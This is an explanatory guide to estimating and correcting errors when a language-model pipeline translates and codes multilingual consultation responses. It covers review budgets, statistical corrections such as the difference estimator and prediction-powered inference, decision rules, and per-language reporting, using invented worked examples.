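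The test covered only English-to-German translation. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that pre-marking may favour translation systems built on the same model as the marking software, and GPT-4 came first in their test. For the main sample, saving $150 isn't worth the risk that reviewers will rely on the software's markings. Pre-marking makes more sense in a targeted search, where the aim is to find errors to fix.

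### Three budgets

The budgets below use the same invented rates. Each English reading takes 2 minutes because there is no translation to judge. The small budget covers only one reviewer per language, so its fixed time is 6 hours per language instead of 10. The large budget allows 20 hours per language, mainly because recruitment is harder and there is more adjudication.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
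|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 items per language | 120 items per language, and all 100 in Quechua | 400 items per language, and all 100 in Quechua |
| Second readings | None | 30 items per language | Every item |
| English control | None | 120 items, 30 with a second reading | 400 items, all with a second reading |
| Reading | 15 hours | 41.5 hours | 197 hours |
| Fixed work, including English | 30 hours | 55 hours | 110 hours |
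| Targeted search | 5 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 50 hours, $3,000 | 106.5 hours, about $6,200 | 347 hours, about $19,500 |

Even a review on the small budget can reveal a serious failure. If the reviewer finds 12 errors in 60 Hausa responses, the interval for the error rate is about 12% to 31%, which is enough to justify stopping to fix the pipeline. One error in 60 Spanish responses gives an interval of 0.3% to 9%, so the ministry can say that it found no sign of widespread misreading, but not that the pipeline processes Spanish accurately. On this budget, the ministry also can't report agreement between reviewers or say that the pipeline treats any language worse than English.

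With the medium budget, the ministry can publish a range for each language's error rate, such as 15% to 27% for Hausa, and detect a large gap between a language's error rate and English's. It can also roughly estimate how often reviewers agree. It can't reliably distinguish Arabic's 4% error rate from Filipino's 8%.

The large budget gives a slightly better than 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reviewers also read every Hausa and Quechua response, so the error rates for those languages have no sampling error. The reviewers have time to correct many of the errors they find.

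Before spending that much, the ministry should find out what it would cost to have translators code all 8,000 non-English responses themselves, as Pew did. At 40 words per response, full translation would cost roughly $32,000 at Linguistica's prices and $70,000 at Global Language Strategies' prices, if the latter's rate for "other languages" covers Hausa and Quechua. If coding again costs a quarter as much as translation, it would cost $8,000 to $17,500, less than the large review. The ministry would still need to check the coders' work, and it would have no translations to quote. Coding everything is also less attractive for larger consultations. With ten times as many responses, it would cost about ten times as much, while the review samples for the larger languages would hardly have to grow.

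## From review results to corrected findings

After the review, the ministry knows roughly how often the pipeline misreads each language, but not whether the pipeline's findings are wrong. Suppose one theme is "Speak to a person", for people who want a human on the phone. In an invented sample of 120 Hausa responses, the reviewers and the pipeline disagree 17 times about whether a response belongs there. That is an error rate of 14%, but its effect on the finding depends on the direction of the errors. If the pipeline missed the theme 9 times and wrongly assigned it 8 times, the errors almost cancel out. If it missed the theme 15 times and wrongly assigned it twice, the theme's true share of responses is about 11 percentage points higher than the pipeline's figure.

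### Random errors and errors tied to a group

Errors that affect every language equally mostly shrink the differences between language groups. Suppose the pipeline finds 80% of the responses that mention a theme, whatever the language, and wrongly assigns the theme to 5% of the rest. If 40% of Arabic speakers and 20% of Spanish speakers mention it, the pipeline reports 35% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the reported share is still higher for Arabic speakers. Errors that depend on the language, or on who is writing, can hide a real gap, create a false one or reverse the order.

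*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports errors of this kind in a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers asked parents, in Bengali or Rohingya, about their hopes for their eldest child. The language models read English machine translations, much as in the ministry's pipeline. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared 19 of these codes with the answers of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2.

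ChatGPT made the same decision as the sociologists 91% of the time. But most codes were rare, and it assigned them too often. Parents expressed secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as often in ChatGPT's.

Ashwin and his co-authors then tested whether the errors were related to the parents' refugee status, sex, education, income and other traits, and found that for many of the codes they were. The sociologists' coding showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their hosts did, while ChatGPT's coding showed no such difference. ChatGPT's coding also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions if their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' coding didn't support.

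Small models trained on the sociologists' codes did better. They were right 97% of the time, and their errors were related to the parents' traits for only one code. But they had an advantage, because they learned from the same coders who supplied the right answers. The study also doesn't separate translation errors from coding errors. Its models are old, though the journal version (2025) also covers Llama 3 and reaches the same main conclusion. The ministry can easily run the same test by checking, for each theme, whether the gap between reviewers and machine differs by language, region or age.

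The Incubator for AI ran a similar check on Consult. Reviewers changed the themes for 27.0% of responses from people with a disability or health condition and 27.6% of responses from people without one. These similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but they could also have occurred if reviewers had mostly added themes for one group and removed them for the other.

Even highly accurate machine labels can produce misleading findings. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

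### Correcting a share with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect medical tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text, and it works for themes too:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of responses mentioning the theme that the machine finds. Specificity is the share of the other responses that it correctly leaves out. (The earlier adjustment for strict and lenient reviewers used the same formula.)

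Suppose the machine assigns "Speak to a person" to 20% of English responses and 20% of Hausa responses. Specificity is 0.98 in both languages, but sensitivity is 0.90 in English and only 0.60 in Hausa.

- English: (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or 20.5%
- Hausa: (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or 31.0%

The machine's counts showed a tie, but Hausa speakers ask for a person about one and a half times as often as the other group. Working through the Hausa counts confirms this. If 124 of the 400 responses (31%) mention the theme, the machine finds about 74 of them and wrongly adds about 6, so it reports 80, or 20%.

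Each language needs its own sensitivity and specificity. If the machine had assigned the theme to 18% of Hausa responses, correcting with the English rates would give 18.2%, below the figure for English speakers, while correcting with the Hausa rates would give 27.6%, well above it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal when comparing two AI models' answers to biology questions. Using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

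Fiedler also recommends checking the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting the result. Here it is 0.88 for English and 0.58 for Hausa. As it approaches zero, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected share.

The formula can also give a negative share for a rare theme. If the machine assigns a theme to 1% of Hausa responses and the specificity is 0.98, the corrected share is −1.7%. The formula is subtracting more false assignments than all the assignments the machine made, so at least one of the estimated rates must be wrong. Even a positive corrected share may be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, which the formula corrected to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated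 from only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 points, so its 95% interval includes zero and extends to nearly 10%.

### The difference estimator

If reviewers have read a random sample of the same responses, a simpler correction usually works better:

corrected share = machine's share of all responses + average of (reviewer − machine) in the sample

The reviewer and the machine each mark a sampled response 1 if the theme is present and 0 if it isn't. In the invented Hausa sample, the reviewers found the theme in 15 responses where the machine missed it, and rejected it in 2 where the machine had assigned it. The reviewers' average is therefore higher than the machine's by (15 − 2) ÷ 120, or 10.8 percentage points. Adding this to the machine's 20% gives a corrected estimate of 30.8%.

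Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other statistics, and noted that their formula for an average is the same estimator. The difference estimator requires no assumption about how good the machine is. A poor machine widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

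To get an interval for these 400 responses, the ministry divides the standard deviation of the gaps by the square root of the sample size, multiplies the result by 1.96 and applies the finite-population correction. The table compares the resulting margin with two alternatives. The English sample also has 120 items, with 3 missed themes and 2 wrongly assigned ones.

| Method | English (12,000 responses) | Hausa (400 responses) |
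|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' answers alone | 20.8% ± 7.2 | 30.8% ± 6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 20.8% ± 4.1 | 30.8% ± 7.9 |
| Difference estimator | 20.8% ± 3.6 | 30.8% ± 5.4 |

The three methods give the same shares because the machine happened to assign the theme to exactly 20% of each sample, but their margins differ. For Hausa, the sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the machine, because only 37 of the 120 responses contribute to the estimate of sensitivity. The correction is still useful when the error rates have to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier consultation, but then the ministry has to assume that those rates haven't changed.

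Hausa speakers ask for a person 10 percentage points more often than English speakers, according to the difference estimator, with an interval of 3.5 to 16.5 points. The ministry can therefore report this difference, which did not appear in the machine's counts.

The estimator also works for a theme that isn't on the machine's list. The machine's share for such a theme is 0%, so if reviewers find "Doesn't work in my language" in 12 of the 120 Hausa responses, the average gap is 10 points and the corrected share is 10%, give or take 4.5 points. The sensitivity-specificity formula doesn't work here because it would divide by zero.

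The Department for Transport advises readers to treat theme shares as estimates, and presents the shares with intervals calculated by resampling. That is good practice, but resampling the machine's labels alone wouldn't account for errors in those labels. For "Speak to a person" in Hausa, it would give an interval of about 16% to 24%, which doesn't include 31%.

### Design-based supervised learning

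Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for researchers who want to use the labels in a regression, for instance to see whether Hausa speakers still ask for a person more often once age and region are taken into account. It gives each response a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (reviewed ÷ chance of review) × (reviewer's answer − prediction)

"Reviewed" is 1 if a person read the response and 0 if not. The prediction can be the machine's label itself, or the output of a model trained to predict reviewers' answers from the machine's label and other information. (Such a model has to be trained on other responses than the one it predicts.)

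With the machine's label as the prediction, each of the 280 unread Hausa responses keeps its 0 or 1. Each reviewed response had a 0.3 chance of being selected (120 in 400). If the machine missed the theme in a reviewed response, that response's value becomes 0 + 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33. If the machine wrongly assigned the theme, the value becomes 1 − 1 ÷ 0.3, or −2.33. These values make no sense as labels for individual responses, but the average over all 400 is 30.8%, the same as before.

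### What the corrections assume

Both methods need a random sample with known selection probabilities, so the earlier rules about weighting doubtful items and leaving out hand-picked ones also apply.

The sample also has to be separate from any data used to improve the machine. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls using the same data for both "double-dipping". A machine tuned on the sampled responses will do better on them than on the rest, so the correction will be too small and the interval too narrow.

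A third assumption is that the reviewers are right, but they often disagree. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second correction based on an adjudicator's checks of some of the reviewers' answers. For example, if two reviewers agree on 100 items and split on 20, the adjudicator might check all the splits and a random 20 of the agreed items. Each agreed item the adjudicator overturns then counts as five. In simulations, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the adjudicated answers alone, provided the reviewers' answers were informative. The method still relies on the adjudicator being right.

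Machine labels add the least precision in the languages where the machine is weakest. The ministry would have to read about 460 English responses but only 165 Hausa ones to match the difference estimator's margins with reviewers' answers alone. The machine's labels therefore save about 340 readings in English and 45 in Hausa. If reviewers read only 30 Hausa responses, the margin would be about 12 points.

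If the machine is poor enough, the plain difference estimator does worse than the reviewers' answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this risk by giving the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative. For Hausa, the best weight is about 0.76, but using it narrows the margin only from 5.4 points to 5.2. Because the weight has to be estimated, the method can still do worse than reviewers alone. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, it does better only if the correlation between machine and reviewers exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of items reviewed. That threshold is 0.09 for 120 items and 0.24 for 20.

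*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the number of human labels. For one theme, the number needed is roughly 3.84 × the share of items on which reviewers and the machine disagree ÷ the square of the margin of error. A margin of 5 points requires about 65 items in English and, after the finite-population correction, about 140 in Hausa.

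### Testing whether the conclusions change

The ministry only needs to correct the numbers behind the findings the report will rely on, such as "Hausa speakers mostly leave the decision to officials". It is better to list those findings and check whether each still holds after correction than to check every gap, because with 15 themes in five languages, a few of the 75 gaps would probably look significant by chance.

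In its evaluation of Consult, the Incubator for AI ranked the themes for each question by how often the tool had assigned them, then ranked them again after the reviewers' changes. Across 17 questions and 140 themes, themes moved half a rank on average. The largest move was three places, only four themes moved more than two, and the order didn't change on five questions. Policy teams often care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, so comparing the rankings is closer to what they need than an F1 score.

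Ranks can stay the same while counts change, though. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool's counts were probably too low overall. The order stayed the same because the additions were spread across themes. The reviewers had seen the tool's answers first, so blind reviewers might have made larger changes.

This measure has a bigger problem in a multilingual consultation, where it can exclude concerns specific to small language groups. The evaluators left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places in the ranking. In the invented consultation, 5% is 1,000 responses, but Hausa and Quechua speakers sent only 500 between them. Even if all of them made the same complaint, it would be left out if nobody else made it.

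The ministry can instead rank themes and apply the 5% threshold within each language. For Hausa, that threshold is 20 responses. The table uses invented figures for the same sample of 120.

| Theme in Hausa responses | Machine's share | Corrected share | Machine's rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 36% | 34% | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the decision to health officials | 26% | 18% | 2 | 4 |
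| Privacy | 22% | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| Speak to a person | 20% | 31% | 4 | 2 |
| Doesn't work in my language | Not listed | 10% | None | 5 |

The four listed themes move one place on average, twice as far as in Consult's evaluation. Trust in officials is no longer the second most common theme, and a theme that was missing now appears. Rank changes also need intervals. The gap between "Speak to a person" and "Leave the decision to health officials" is too large to be due to sampling error, but the gap between "Leave the decision to health officials" and "Privacy" is too small to establish their order.

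### Decision rules to set before the review

The ministry should write down how it will respond to each possible result before anyone sees the results. Otherwise someone will argue against fixing the pipeline because Hausa accounts for only 2% of responses and the fix would delay publication by a month.

The rules below are an invented example and are applied in order. The intervals estimate the share of responses with a major error and come from the earlier example with 120 items per language.

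| Condition | Action | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| The language has fewer than 150 responses, or the pipeline has already failed a second review | People process every response | Quechua |
| The lower end of the interval is above 10% | Repair the pipeline | Hausa (15% to 27%) |
| The upper end is above 15% | Review more items, then decide | None |
| Correction changes a listed finding | Publish the corrected estimate | Filipino (5% to 14%) |
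| None of these | Accept the machine's counts | Spanish (0.5% to 6%), Arabic (2% to 9%) |

The thresholds depend on what is at stake. A ministry deciding whether to close clinics should set them lower, and it can use an acceptance test instead of an interval if it only needs a pass or fail result. Without the third rule, the ministry could accept a language because it had too little evidence to reject it.

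Correcting the estimate takes little work, but it changes only the total. It doesn't show which of the unread responses were processed incorrectly, so the ministry still can't quote them or send them to the right department. Someone also has to rewrite each affected sentence in the summary, such as the claim that Filipino speakers were content to leave the decision to officials.

Repair makes the most sense when the review log points to one or two causes, such as a missing theme or a mistranslated idiom. Ashwin and his co-authors suggest replacing the language model with a small model trained on human codes. But they had hundreds of coded interviews to train it on, and the ministry would have to read all of its Hausa responses to code that many.

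### A fresh sample after every repair

Suppose the technical team studies the Hausa errors, adds the missing theme and gives the translation model a list of idioms. It runs the 120 reviewed responses again, and the number with a major error falls from 24 to 4. This test is biased because the team used the same responses to fix the pipeline. The ministry should draw another 120 at random from the 280 that nobody has read. If reviewers find major errors in 10 of them, the estimated rate for the 280 is 8%, with an interval of 5% to 13%. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the 3% rate in the old sample suggested.

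The responses in the old sample already have human codes, so the ministry can publish those codes and use the repaired pipeline only for the rest. Reviewers have to go back and code the first 120 responses for the new theme. The team can also rerun the old sample after each later change to check that old errors haven't returned.

A repair for Hausa can worsen results in other languages that share its instructions or theme list. The ministry should rerun the whole pipeline, see which Spanish, Arabic, Filipino and English responses changed themes, and have reviewers read a random sample of the changed ones. If many responses in a language changed for the worse, that language needs a fresh full sample too.

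New responses can also make an old review out of date. The Department for Work and Pensions began generating themes before its consultation had closed, so the Incubator for AI had reviewers check 200 more responses to each question afterwards. Agreement was slightly higher than before. A ministry that reviews an early batch should also check later responses, especially if a community organisation sends in most of the Quechua or Hausa responses in the final week.

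### A one-page report for each language

The ministry can publish one page per language in the same format. The example is invented and describes Hausa before the repair.

| Field | Entry for Hausa |
|---|---|
| Responses and items reviewed | 400 responses, 120 reviewed, drawn at random |
| Versions | Second version of the rubric, third version of the theme list |
| Reviewers | Two native speakers, from Kano and Sokoto, who coded each response before seeing the machine's answer |
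| Major errors | 24 of 120, or 20% (95% interval 15% to 27%) |
| English control | 8 of 120, or 7% (3% to 13%) |
| Agreement | On 30 items read by both: both passed 22, both flagged 5, only the first flagged 2, only the second flagged 1. Kappa 0.71 (about 0.4 to 1) |
| Unresolved cases | 3 items with two possible readings and 2 that nobody could judge. Counting all 5 as errors would raise the rate to 24% |
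| Findings that changed | "Speak to a person" rises from 20% to 31% (25% to 36%). "Doesn't work in my language" was missing and appears in about 10% |
| Not checked | The other 280 responses, the wording of translations for quotation, and expressions used mainly in Niger |
| Decision | Repair the pipeline and draw a fresh sample, under rules set before the review |

The "not checked" field should never be blank, even for Quechua, where reviewers read every response but may not have checked every claim in the summary. A language that nobody has reviewed also gets a page, with the number of responses, the word "unverified" and a list of where the ministry looked for reviewers.
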